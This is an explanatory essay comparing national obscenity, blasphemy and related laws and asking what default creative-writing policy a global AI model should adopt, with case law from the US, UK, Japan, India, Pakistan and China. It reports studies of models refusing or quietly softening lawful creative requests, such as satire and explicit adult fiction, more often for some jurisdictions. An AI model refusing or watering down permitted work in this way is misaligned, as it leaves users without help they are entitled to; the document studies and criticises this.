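# National Laws on Artistic Expression and the Choice of a Default for a Global AI Model

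## Why one creative request can be lawful in one country and criminal in another

A large language model is an AI system that writes text on request. People use these models to write stories, satire and song lyrics, as well as emails and computer code. A developer usually trains one model and offers it in most of the world at once, but each country has its own laws on what an author may write. Obscenity laws punish sexual material that offends a legal standard of decency. Blasphemy laws punish insults to a religion, its sacred figures or its believers' feelings. Hate speech laws punish expression that attacks people for their race, religion or a similar trait. Other rules govern violent fiction. All of these rules vary by country.

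A writer in New York and a writer in Lahore can type the same request into the same AI model, and the resulting story may be ordinary comic fiction in New York but grounds for a criminal charge in Lahore. Anyone who sets creative policy for a global model therefore has to pick a default, which is what the model does when neither the law, the business deploying it nor the user has specified anything else.

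Four test requests make the problem concrete:

- Request A: an explicit love scene between two adults in a literary novel.
- Request B: a comic story about a prophet whom a living religion reveres.
- Request C: a graphic torture scene in a horror novel.
- Request D: a monologue by a neo-Nazi narrator in an anti-fascist play.

All four have a clear artistic purpose. None involves a child or instructions for a crime, either of which would make the decision to refuse easy almost anywhere.

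The comparison covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India, Pakistan and China, which span most of the range of legal attitudes to speech. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) ranked six jurisdictions by how well their law protects expression made with generative AI. The United States came first with 93.8%, India fifth with 58.5% and China last with 12%. A single ranking doesn't show that countries are strict about different things. Germany restricts Nazi symbols and propaganda but mostly allows explicit novels for adults. Japan protects political satire but prosecutes explicit sexual material. India has a secular constitution but penalises outraging religious feelings, while Pakistan prescribes death for insulting the Prophet Muhammad. The United Kingdom's obscenity statute has a defence for literature and art, and a prosecution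 under it led to the European judgment on public morals discussed below.

### Law, behaviour policy, default and refusal

A law is a rule that a state enforces, while a behaviour policy is a developer's written set of rules for what its model will produce. The policy need not match any country's law, because a developer can forbid content that is legal everywhere or allow content that is punishable in some countries.

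The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised, is a detailed public example. It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules bind everyone, and only OpenAI can vary system rules. The lower levels are, in order, instructions from operators (businesses that build products on the model, which OpenAI calls "developers"), instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. Applicable law belongs to the system level, and OpenAI notes that it may depend on where the operator and the user are.

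This scheme treats the four test requests differently. Requests A and C fall under a system-level rule against erotica and extreme gore, with an exception for artistic and other suitable contexts. An explicit scene in a literary novel seems to fit that exception, but in OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer declines the explicit part and offers a non-graphic version. Nobody in the example mentions a novel, so it is unclear how much that context would change the answer. For request B, the nearest rule is the one on hateful content, which protects groups of people, including religious groups, but its wording does not cover a prophet. Request D is the most awkward. Two root rules apply to it, one against praising violent extremism and one against demeaning protected groups. Both allow critical or educational treatment,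 but neither mentions drama, and a theatre company that built a scriptwriting tool on the model could not loosen either rule.

Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind in the constitution for its Claude models. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour and otherwise asks the model to apply broad principles with judgment. Anthropic concedes that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in unforeseen situations. A neo-Nazi character who speaks only so that the audience will recoil from him is a fair example. When the model relies on judgment, however, a playwright cannot look up beforehand whether it will help write such a character.

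A refusal is a response that declines the task or replaces it with something materially different. By that definition, the non-graphic train story is a refusal, however friendly its tone. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, similarly counted as a refusal a "satirical" limerick that contained no criticism of its target. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that flat refusals had become rare by 2025, with modest evidence of a softer kind in which the model argues against the position the user asked for. Counting only flat refusals will miss the softened love scene and the uncritical satire.

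### Where a model's behaviour is set

Suppose a novelist sends request C, the torture scene, through a fiction-writing app. At least four layers affect what comes back.

The developer first trains the model, selecting and filtering the text it learns from, then adjusting it with further examples and rewards until it tends to answer in the preferred way. This tendency stays with the model in every product and every country. The system prompt then gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. The app's operator might write there that all users are adults who want uncut horror, and this will help if the developer's policy lets operators decide such things. An output filter is a separate program that screens the finished text and can block a scene the model has already written. Finally, the product may offer user settings, such as a switch for mature content that works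 only after an age check.

A behaviour policy mostly describes how the developer wants the trained model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a target, usually written for zero to three months ahead, and lists reasons why actual behaviour departs from it. Training can lag behind the text or teach something unintended, and it cannot cover every case. The model may therefore not fulfil request C even if the policy permits it.

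Developers can vary prompts, filters and settings by country, but training is much harder to confine. An Oversight Board experiment suggests that its effects can reach users in other countries. In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority. The researchers sent every query from Australia, switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters and used the same bland system prompt. The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% about the restrictive ones.

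Because user location, prompt and optional filters were held constant, the gap probably comes from the models themselves, although the Board could not tell whether training data, later adjustment or deliberate restriction caused it. The size of the gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 16% in one group to 59% in the other, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0% to 30%. Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group, so learning from the world's text does not inevitably produce the gap. The experiment tested political criticism, and its percentages can't safely be applied to love scenes or horror. But in those genres too, a restriction that resembles one country's law can reach a user whom that law does not govern.

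### The international baseline

Since national laws conflict, it helps to have a standard outside them, and the usual candidate is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers", and expressly includes ideas "in the form of art". It lets states restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, along with any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Of the seven countries, all have ratified the Covenant except China, which has only signed it. The treaty binds states rather than companies,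 so a developer that adopts it as a standard does so voluntarily.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the most authoritative reading of Article 19, from the expert body that monitors the treaty. It confirmed that the right covers artistic expression, even when deeply offensive, and set out the three-part test for restrictions. First, a restriction must rest on a law precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Second, it must serve one of the aims listed in Article 19. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, which means that it must help achieve the aim and be the least intrusive measure that would do so. Every restriction must meet all three requirements, including a ban on incitement under Article 20.

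The case of *The Little Red Schoolbook* shows how the steps work and where they no longer lead to a single answer. In 1970 the London publisher Richard Handyside bought the British rights to the book, a Danish reference work for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. Translations circulated freely in most member states of the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. In London, police seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies Handyside had printed. Magistrates convicted him under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, fined him £50 in all and ordered the seized books destroyed. That Act did not extend to Scotland, where a Glasgow magistrate acquitted a bookseller charged over the book under a local Act, though it is uncertain whether that case concerned the original or a revised edition.

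Handyside took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Handyside v. The United Kingdom* (1976), the Court applied Article 10 of the European Convention, which has nearly the same structure as Article 19 of the Covenant. The restriction met the first requirement because the 1959 Act was a law and Handyside accepted that the English courts had applied it correctly. On the second, he argued that the authorities had used morality as a pretext for silencing a left-wing publisher. The judges disagreed, partly because the authorities had let a revised edition circulate with its anti-authoritarian passages intact and in places strengthened. The third requirement was necessity, which the Court placed somewhere between "indispensable" and merely "useful" and tied to a "pressing social need". It gave weight to the age of the intended readers, twelve to eighteen, and to the book's low price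 and planned wide circulation.

The European Court of Human Rights found no uniform European conception of morals and reasoned that national authorities could judge local needs better than an international judge because they are in constant contact with their own societies. It called this latitude the margin of appreciation. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, describes the margin that the Court accepted as a wide one. The Court keeps the final ruling, however, and it held in the same judgment that free expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". It still decided, by thirteen votes to one, that Handyside's conviction in England was not a violation, even though most other member states had let the book circulate. The uncensored text appeared in Britain in 2014, according to EachOther's account of the case, *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

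Judge Mosler, the lone dissenter on this point, thought the conviction failed at the third step. Roughly 90% of the print run had reached the public, so the measures could not have protected the young people they were meant to protect. He also found it hard to see why London needed a measure that other parts of the United Kingdom had done without.

The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation. A state that invokes morals must show the precise threat and a direct and immediate connection between that threat and the expression. It must also draw its idea of morals from more than one tradition. Handyside would have had a better chance under that standard, because the London appeal court had heard sixteen expert witnesses who disagreed widely about the book's effect on children. Under the margin, request A can legitimately be a crime in one country and lawful in a neighbouring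 one, whereas the Committee's approach requires each state to prove its case. On request B, the Committee goes further and considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant unless they target incitement of the kind described in Article 20.

The Court deferred to national authorities because they are close to a particular public. A developer choosing one default for the whole world lacks that closeness, so it cannot simply claim the same margin of appreciation.

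### How a model differs from a bookshop or a social platform

Most of this law developed around finished works. The English court that judged the *Schoolbook* had all 208 pages. The 1959 Act required it to consider the effect of the article "taken as a whole" on likely readers, and then allowed expert evidence on literary or artistic merit. A model that receives request A has only a few lines of instruction and perhaps a preceding chapter, so it cannot assess a whole work. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant rarely has information about a user's full situation, intent or later use of the text, so it cannot easily tell a novelist from someone who only claims to be writing a novel.

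A bookshop sells to the public, and Handyside's offence was having obscene books for publication for gain. A model typically writes for one private reader before anything is published, and that reader may still cut, rewrite or delete the scene. Countries differ on whether a crime has already occurred at that stage and who committed it.

Social platforms are a closer comparison, since they too operate worldwide under conflicting laws. But a platform deals with posts that already exist. It can geo-block a post, withholding it in one country and leaving it up elsewhere, and tell the author. The Oversight Board regards geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to comply with bad laws than removing the post everywhere. When a model declines to write something, there is no text to withhold in one country and show in another. An operator can still vary prompts and filters by country, but reluctance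 learned in training applies to everyone, including people using editing tools, games and writing apps that other companies have built on the model.

Refusals of this kind are also hard to contest because the user may not notice them. A novelist who asks for a torture scene and gets a cut to the next morning may conclude that the model writes dull horror. Handyside, by contrast, knew what the police had taken and why, and he could argue about it in open court for five years.

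## Check the sexual content of a work against obscenity law

*Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's 1928 novel about an aristocrat's wife and her husband's gamekeeper, is one of the closest matches to request A. In 1957, Japan's Supreme Court upheld convictions over a translation. A London jury acquitted the English publisher, Penguin Books, in 1960. In 1964, India's Supreme Court upheld a Bombay bookseller's conviction over the novel. Lawrence's literary standing was never seriously in doubt, but the courts in each country gave it different legal weight. A policy writer therefore needs to know the steps a court follows as well as its definition of obscenity.

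### United States: a work with serious value is not obscene

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), the justices considered the conviction of a man who had mailed sexually explicit brochures to people who had not asked for them. They held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene material, but they kept the category narrow. A jury can find a work obscene only if it answers yes to all of these questions:

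1. Would the average person, applying contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex?
2. Does the work show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines?
3. Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

Jurors may judge prurience and offensiveness by the standards of their own community, so the same page could be obscene in one state and lawful in another. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that artistic value depends instead on whether a reasonable person would find it in the work, whatever most people in the area think. The value must be serious, and the *Miller* majority noted that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not save an otherwise obscene book. An earlier test had required prosecutors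 to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", but the majority considered that burden almost impossible to meet and dropped it.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that text without pictures can be obscene, even when the buyer is a consenting adult. A Los Angeles bookseller had sold an undercover officer *Suite 69*, a plain-covered paperback of repetitive sexual description with barely any plot. The majority gave books a "preferred place" among forms of expression but did not exempt them from obscenity law. The Court sent the case back for review under the new test and in 1974 declined to hear it again, which left the conviction in place.

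*Kaplan* is a weak precedent against a literary novel. The majority noted that since 1957 the Court had held books obscene in only one earlier case and had regularly reversed convictions over others. *Miller* is still the governing test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Miller v. California*. A love scene in a serious novel should not make the book obscene under that test, because a work is obscene only if it lacks serious value as a whole.

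### England and Wales: the likely reader, then the public good

The UK's *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, which was used against Handyside, makes obscenity depend on who is likely to read the work. A court asks whether the work, taken as a whole, would tend to "deprave and corrupt" those readers, which means making them morally worse, not just disgusting them. If the prosecution proves this tendency, the publisher can still avoid conviction by proving that publication serves the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art or learning. In the United States, the prosecutor has to show that the work lacks such merit.

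Few publishers now have to use this defence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, treats a prosecution as unlikely if the sex shown is consensual, causes no serious harm and has no other close link to crime, and if the audience is neither under 18 nor otherwise vulnerable. BBC News' *Obscene porn rules relaxed in England and Wales* explained that earlier, stricter guidance listed some acts that consenting adults could lawfully perform but not lawfully show in photographs or videos. Novels had become hard to prosecute successfully well before that change. English PEN's *The protection of public health and morals* traces this to the trial of the book *Inside Linda Lovelace*, after which a prosecution over anything with conceivable literary merit was unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors later took no action over the novel *American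 Psycho*.

The Act still matters to anyone offering a text generator, because it covers words, carries up to five years in prison and treats sending a text to one other person as publication. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 2012 appeal judgment that applied the Act to a one-to-one internet conversation involving fantasies of child abuse.

### Japan: art can soften obscenity but does not excuse it

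Under Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code, anyone who distributes obscene documents, drawings or electronic data faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 2.5 million yen, or both. The article has no separate defence for art.

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon case of translation and publication of Lady Chatterley's Lover* (1957) defines a work as obscene if it needlessly stimulates sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and runs counter to good sexual morals. The judges accepted that the novel was art and that it differed from ordinary pornography. They still found the translation obscene because of twelve passages, reasoning that a text can be both artistic and obscene, and that artistic skill might even make a passage more arousing. Neither the author's sincerity nor the publisher's belief that the book was lawful changed the result. The judges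 also treated obscenity as a question of law that they should answer from society's "collective conscience", even if much of the public had come to disagree.

Later judges gave art more weight. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the method of determining the obscene nature of a document* (1980) lists what a judge should consider in a written work: how explicit the sexual passages are, how much of the text they occupy, how they relate to its ideas and structure, and how far its artistic qualities moderate the sexual stimulus. The judge then decides whether the text as a whole appeals mainly to sexual interest. The court found the story obscene because an explicit scene made up its core "in terms of both quantity and quality".

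Obscenity law gives images less latitude. Megumi Igarashi, an artist who works as Rokudenashiko, sent supporters a 3D scan of her genitals and argued that they could use the data to make their own art. The Supreme Court of Japan held in *Judgment concerning the method of making examination and determination* (2020) that the artistic character of visual data depends only on how the data looks on a screen or in print, not on the project around it. The Japan Times reported in *Japan top court rejects vagina kayak artist's obscenity appeal* (2020) that Igarashi had to pay 400,000 yen. Yet the lower courts had cleared her decorated sculptures of the same subject because they did not sexually stimulate viewers, according to The Japan Times' *Vagina artist Megumi Igarashi continues her battle with Japan's definition of obscenity* (2017).

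Japan's obscenity law is much stricter on paper than in its enforcement against prose. A Japanese publisher eventually issued the complete *Lady Chatterley*, and even a very conservative prosecutor would struggle to bring a case over it, according to The Independent's *Lady Chatarei gives Japanese a taste for DH Rorensu*. The author and publisher of an erotic manga went on trial in 2002, and both lost. According to Red Circle Authors' *Japan's first manga obscenity trial took place in 2002*, it was the country's first obscenity trial in at least two decades.

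### Germany, India, Pakistan and China

The laws of the other four countries differ most in how they treat art. Germany's constitution protects it, India and China make an exception for it in their criminal law, and Pakistan's obscenity section has no exception for literature.

| Country | Standard | Artistic defence | Text and images | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Adults may buy most pornography; section 184 of the Criminal Code mainly protects minors and unwilling viewers | Courts must weigh artistic freedom against youth protection; a pornographic novel can be art (*Mutzenbacher* ruling, 1990) | Both covered | Up to 1 year or a fine; up to 3 years for distributing violent or animal pornography |
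| India | Lascivious, prurient, or tending to deprave and corrupt; judges have applied community standards since *Aveek Sarkar* (2014) | Yes, if publication serves the public good through science, literature, art or learning | Both covered; online publication carries heavier penalties | First offence: up to 2 years and a fine in print; up to 5 years for sexually explicit material online |
| Pakistan | Section 292 of the Penal Code bans "obscene" works without defining the word | None for literature; an exception covers religious use | Both covered | Up to 3 months, a fine, or both |
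| China | Explicit depiction of sexual acts or blatant promotion of sex | Yes, for erotic content in works of literary or artistic value | Both covered, with separate numerical thresholds for punishment | For profit: up to 3 years, rising to life in the gravest cases; otherwise up to 2 years |

Maximum sentences are a poor guide to how free writers are. The maximum is three months in Pakistan and five years in England, but an English novelist has a public-good defence and is rarely prosecuted. Pakistan's provision comes from the colonial code that India also inherited. India added a public-good exception in 1969, after a bookseller had been convicted for selling *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

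### The prosecutions of danmei authors in China

China's exception for works of artistic value has done little to protect writers of danmei, a genre of fiction about love between men, written and read mostly by women. Rules from 1988 on identifying obscene publications list explicit descriptions of homosexual acts alongside "other" sexual perversions. Sentences depend heavily on copies, clicks and earnings, so a popular author faces a longer sentence than one with few readers, even if their scenes are equally explicit.

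In October 2018 a court in Wuhu, Anhui province, sentenced an author known as Tianyi to ten and a half years in prison for making and selling obscene material for profit. She had sold about 7,000 copies of a self-published danmei novel and earned roughly 150,000 yuan. Another danmei author, Shenhai Xiansheng, reportedly received four years in 2019, but for illegal business operations. That charge punishes publishing without a state licence, so literary merit is not a defence.

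In 2024 the police began pursuing authors who posted on Haitang, a fiction site based in Taiwan. Late that year a court in Anhui reportedly sentenced one of the best-paid, who wrote as Yuan Shang Bai Yun Jian, to four and a half years in prison, while some who repaid their earnings received suspended sentences. Police in Lanzhou began summoning more Haitang authors in 2025. That June a defence lawyer told the BBC that police around the country had arrested at least 30 authors since February, nearly all women in their twenties. The outcomes of most of those cases have not been publicly confirmed.

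Romano (2026), in *The Global Crackdown on Creativity*, states that police arrested MXTX, the genre's best-known author, for creating the characters of *Heaven Official's Blessing*, but gives no charge, date or sentence. No official source has confirmed the widely repeated claim that she went to prison for illegal business operations, so a policy writer should not rely on it. Chinese prosecutors have also used the obscenity offence against the developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot.

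### When European judges defer to local morals

Two later judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show how wide the margin of appreciation from *Handyside* is for art made for adults.

*Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988) concerned three large, sexually explicit paintings that Josef Felix Müller made for a public exhibition in Fribourg. Entry was free, with no age limit or warning, and the authorities acted after a man complained about his young daughter's reaction. Swiss courts fined Müller and the organisers and confiscated the paintings. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 10 protects art but held, by six votes to one, that the convictions did not violate it. Müller had shown similar work elsewhere in Switzerland without trouble, but the majority held that the Fribourg courts could still apply local standards.

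*Akdaş v. Turkey* (2010) had the opposite outcome. Rahmi Akdaş had published a Turkish translation of *Les Onze Mille Verges*, an extremely explicit 1907 novel by the French poet Guillaume Apollinaire. Turkish courts fined him and ordered the copies seized. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this violated his freedom of expression. It gave weight to the century that had passed since the book first appeared in France and to its many editions in several languages. The court held that the novel had become part of a European literary heritage, and that a state could not use its margin of appreciation to keep readers of one language from it.

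In *Akdaş*, the judges gave most weight to the book's reputation, which a newly generated scene cannot have. In that respect, request A is closer to *Müller*. But Müller's paintings confronted anyone who walked in, including children, while the novelist in request A has asked for the scene and will read it in private. If the model's user is an adult, the strongest reason for deferring to Fribourg largely disappears.

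### Sexual content involving minors

The laws come closest to agreement on sexualised depictions of minors. All seven countries have ratified the United Nations' Optional Protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography, adopted in 2000. It requires states to criminalise the production and distribution of child pornography, which it defines as representation "by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity. A ban on such depictions is therefore the obvious first entry in a model's floor, the set of limits that no region, operator or user can switch off.

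States disagree about whether an invented character counts as a child. In a case about computer graphics, the Supreme Court of Japan read Japan's child pornography law as covering only images of a real child, which leaves fictional characters to Article 175. American federal law covers obscene drawings of imaginary minors, but it covers text only if the text meets the *Miller* test. England has special offences for images and uses the 1959 Act for text. German law covers purely fictional writing if someone distributes it. Canada and the Australian state of New South Wales have applied child-abuse-material laws to novels, with opposite results.

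Prosecutors charged Yvan Godbout with producing child pornography for writing *Hansel et Gretel*, a horror novel published in Quebec in 2017 in which a brother and sister suffer abuse as children. Justice Marc-André Blanchard of the Superior Court of Quebec acquitted him in *Godbout c. Procureure générale du Québec* (2020). A Sydney judge convicted Lauren Tesolin-Mastrosa of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material for writing *Daddy's Little Toy*, an erotic novel whose heroine is 18 and role-plays as a small child. She faced up to ten years in prison, but in April 2026 she received an 18-month community order and eight years on the child protection register, as Bolza reported in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*.

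A rule based on the characters' stated ages would have predicted the opposite outcomes, since Godbout's fictional victims were children and Tesolin-Mastrosa's heroine was legally an adult. The outcomes differed partly because the judges faced different questions. Godbout challenged the statute itself under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Blanchard found that the definition covering written descriptions, along with a part of the artistic defence that required the work to pose no undue risk of harm to minors, violated the rights to free expression and to liberty and security. He also found that the government had not justified the violation, according to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Quebec v. Yvan Godbout* (2021). The charge failed because those provisions were invalid. New South Wales has no comparable bill of rights, so the Sydney judge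 had to apply the definition as Parliament wrote it.

That definition covers a person who "appears to be or is implied to be" a child, so giving the heroine an adult age did not by itself exclude the book. Judge Bree Chisholm considered what the prose led readers to picture and found that the book "sexually objectifies children", AAP reported in *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction*. Under New South Wales law, literary merit is a factor but not a complete defence.

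The role of the abuse in each book also mattered. Godbout had argued that his novel neither advocated nor counselled abuse, CJME reported, and that nobody had shown such fiction to harm children. CFJC Today's *Author says acquittal on child pornography charges allows him to 'breathe again'* (2020) reports that Blanchard objected to a law that covered literature of this kind. Chisholm was dealing with a book written as erotica. Tesolin-Mastrosa's barrister stressed that she had meant to write an erotic novel, not child abuse material, which may have helped her at sentencing but could not change the book's content.

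Neither judgment is a firm precedent. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Quebec's application to appeal because it lacked jurisdiction, without ruling on the merits, and prosecutors chose not to contest the acquittals, as Freedom to Read noted in *Quebec Won't Appeal Acquittals of Horror-Novel Author and Publisher*. According to Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*, Tesolin-Mastrosa appealed against both conviction and sentence, with a hearing listed for June 2026. Anyone relying on her case should first check how the appeal ended.

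The two cases support having a model judge a passage by what it sexualises rather than by the age a user types into the prompt. Childlike sexual content is still unsafe when the character is labelled an adult, and a serious novel can acknowledge that abuse happened without sexualising the victim. A developer can keep an absolute ban on sexualised depictions of minors and still let the model help with a survivor's story.

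### Request A in the seven countries

Suppose the novelist is an adult, both lovers are plainly adults, the sex is consensual, and the scene will appear in a novel for adults.

The scene is lawful in the United States because the novel has serious literary value. In England and Wales, it meets all the conditions that make prosecution unlikely, and the public-good defence would be available if prosecutors did act. Germany also allows it, provided that the distributor keeps pornographic material away from minors, so lawful distribution there depends more on age checks than on toning down the prose.

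Japan probably allows an explicit scene that forms a modest part of a novel mainly about other things. The 1957 ruling still stands, but under the 1980 test, courts consider the scene's place in the whole work. The same scene is riskier when it is the entire text, which is how a model usually produces it. American and English law also judge works as a whole, though in both countries a consensual scene between adults has other protection.

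The outcome is less certain in India. The public-good exception fits a literary novel well, but the publisher has to prove that it applies, and failing to do so is riskier online, where the penalties are heavier. In Pakistan the scene could be a crime whatever its quality, because section 292 neither defines obscenity nor exempts literature. China's exception for artistic value should in principle protect the scene, but the danmei cases suggest that an author who publishes online, finds a large readership and earns money from the work cannot rely on that exception, especially if the two lovers are men.

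## Check satire of religion and revered figures against blasphemy and insult laws

Request B, the comic story about a prophet, divides the seven countries differently from the love scene. Japanese law can punish an explicit novel but not mockery of a prophet. In Pakistan, a writer can receive a death sentence for such mockery.

People use the word "blasphemy" for laws with three different purposes, which obscures much of that division. Some laws protect a doctrine or a sacred figure, so an insult is a crime even if nobody feels hurt. Others protect believers' feelings. A third group protects people, and punishes mockery of a religion only if it could lead to hatred, violence or disorder. A joke that insults a prophet but endangers nobody is a crime under a law protecting doctrine, but not under a law against incitement. Many statutes mix these purposes, so it helps to work out which one dominates.

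### Pakistan and India: one colonial law, two outcomes

In the 1920s the Lahore publisher Mahashe Rajpal issued *Rangila Rasul*, a satirical pamphlet about the Prophet Muhammad's marriages. The Lahore High Court acquitted him in 1927 because colonial law punished stirring up enmity between communities but not insulting a religion's founder. Within months the legislature added section 295A to the Indian Penal Code to cover such insults, and India and Pakistan both inherited the section.

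India carried the section over into its new criminal code, in force since July 2024, as section 299. The new text, in Devgan.in's *Chapter XVI*, is almost identical to the old one, reproduced by LatestLaws, but it expressly covers insults made "through electronic means". Both punish insults to the religion of any class of citizens with up to three years in prison, but only if the speaker had a "deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging religious feelings. India's Supreme Court upheld the old section in 1957 on the understanding that it did not cover careless or unintended insults.

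The intent requirement ought to protect most comic writers, but courts apply it unevenly. In *Criminal Appeal No.1545 of 2025* (2025), the Supreme Court of India threw out a case against Imran Pratapgadhi, a member of parliament who had posted a video with an Urdu poem as its soundtrack. Police in Gujarat had accused him under section 299 and other sections. The judges dismissed the case because the poem mentioned no religion or community and was a protest against rulers, according to LawFoyer's *Imran Pratapgadhi v. State of Gujarat & Anr*. They also held that police must read or hear the disputed words before registering a case for promoting enmity between groups, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Officers to 'Read or Hear Words' before Registration of FIR*.

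That ruling is less helpful to a story that is about religion. Priyanka Bharti, a party spokesperson, tore pages from the *Manusmriti*, an ancient Hindu legal text, during a live television debate. ApniLaw's *Section 299 BNS criminalizes deliberate acts intended to insult religious beliefs* reports that the Allahabad High Court let the case against her proceed, reasoning that an educated person could not plead ignorance. The finding was only preliminary, but by the same reasoning a judge could infer malice from almost any novelist's education.

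Pakistan kept section 295-A and in 1986 added section 295-C, which protects the Prophet Muhammad specifically. It punishes anyone who defiles his name in speech, writing or images, whether directly or by "innuendo, or insinuation". The text does not mention intent and has no exception for fiction. It allows either death or life imprisonment, but Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ruled in 1990 that only death was consistent with Islam. The reference to innuendo may be the most dangerous part for satire, which depends on innuendo.

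In October 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Qaiser Ayub, a Christian whom prosecutors accused of publishing blasphemous material online. The judges acquitted his brother Amoon because the prosecution had not proved that he was personally involved (*Christian's Death Sentence Upheld under Blasphemy Law in Pakistan*, Morning Star News, republished by Christian Heritage News, 2026). Amoon had spent almost twelve years in prison (*Pakistan*, IANS, 2026). Qaiser's lawyers have asked for a review (*Pakistan's Supreme Court upholds Christian's death sentence for blasphemy*, Spirit FM).

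Pakistan set up a special court for electronic crimes in 2024, and that October its judge passed another death sentence under section 295-C, according to The Express Tribune's *Man sentenced to death in blasphemy case* (2024). An accusation alone can also be fatal. In April 2017, a mob killed the student Mashal Khan after someone falsely accused him of blasphemy, according to the National Secular Society's *UN tells Pakistan to end blasphemy laws and protect minorities* (2017).

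### Germany, England and the United States

Section 166 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes anyone who publicly reviles a religion or a secular creed in a way likely to disturb the public peace, with a maximum of three years in prison. Convictions are rare, but in 1994 the city of Trier relied on the section to ban *Das Maria-Syndrom*, a comic musical about a virgin birth, and the administrative courts upheld the ban. Because the risk to public peace depends partly on how believers react, a group that threatens unrest has a better chance of getting a work banned than one that doesn't.

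English blasphemy law protected Christian doctrine. When Muslims tried to prosecute Salman Rushdie and his publisher over *The Satanic Verses*, a 1988 novel with dream sequences about a prophet resembling Muhammad, the High Court held that the offence did not cover Islam. Parliament abolished the offence for England and Wales in 2008. The law on stirring up religious hatred covers only threatening words or behaviour and expressly leaves people free to ridicule and insult religions.

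The prosecution of Hamit Coskun, over a protest rather than an artwork, tested how complete that abolition was. In February 2025 Coskun burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London and shouted abuse about Islam. Prosecutors first accused him of causing distress to "the institution of Islam", according to *Hamit Coskun* (Evans, 2026), which was written for a group that campaigned on his side. They later replaced this with a charge of religiously aggravated disorderly behaviour. The original wording treated a religion as the victim, as the blasphemy offences that Parliament abolished in 2008 had done.

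Magistrates convicted Coskun, but he won his appeal to the Crown Court in *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025). The prosecution appealed to the High Court, which dismissed the appeal in February 2026 in *DPP v Coskun* (Warby and Obi, 2026). The High Court had only to decide whether the Crown Court could rationally have acquitted him, and it held that it could. Coskun had been alone, in daylight, for two or three minutes, outside a building where people expect political protest, and he had not singled anyone out.

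Two men attacked him, one with a knife, and the prosecution cited their reaction as evidence that his conduct was likely to cause distress. The Crown Court had already rejected this argument, noting that anger is different from harassment, alarm or distress. It was also wary of letting one person's crime turn someone else's speech into an offence. Parliament had also removed the word "insulting" from this offence in 2013.

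The result does not give general permission to burn holy books. The Crown Court thought that a protest outside a home or place of worship could more easily cause alarm, and Humanists UK's *High Court upholds acquittal for Quran burning* (2026) warns that public order law can still punish religious offence. A written story is legally much safer because passers-by don't come across it in the street. The prosecution service also accepts that England has no blasphemy law, according to Brussels Signal's *UK Quran burner wins landmark blasphemy case* (2026).

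American law protects religious satire most firmly. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down New York's ban on *The Miracle*, a short film by Roberto Rossellini about a peasant woman who takes a stranger for Saint Joseph and believes her pregnancy is miraculous. State officials had revoked the film's licence because they found it "sacrilegious". The Court ruled against them partly because a censor applying such a vague standard would tend to favour the most powerful religions. It also held that government has no legitimate interest in protecting any religion from views its followers dislike.

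### Denmark and Indonesia move in opposite directions

Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017. In December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings had caused diplomatic trouble and raised fears of terrorism, its parliament banned the "inappropriate treatment" of texts with major religious significance, in public or for wider distribution. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The ban applies to acts such as burning or tearing a holy book, so satirical prose and drawings remain legal. Lawmakers also made an exception for artworks in which such an act is a minor part.

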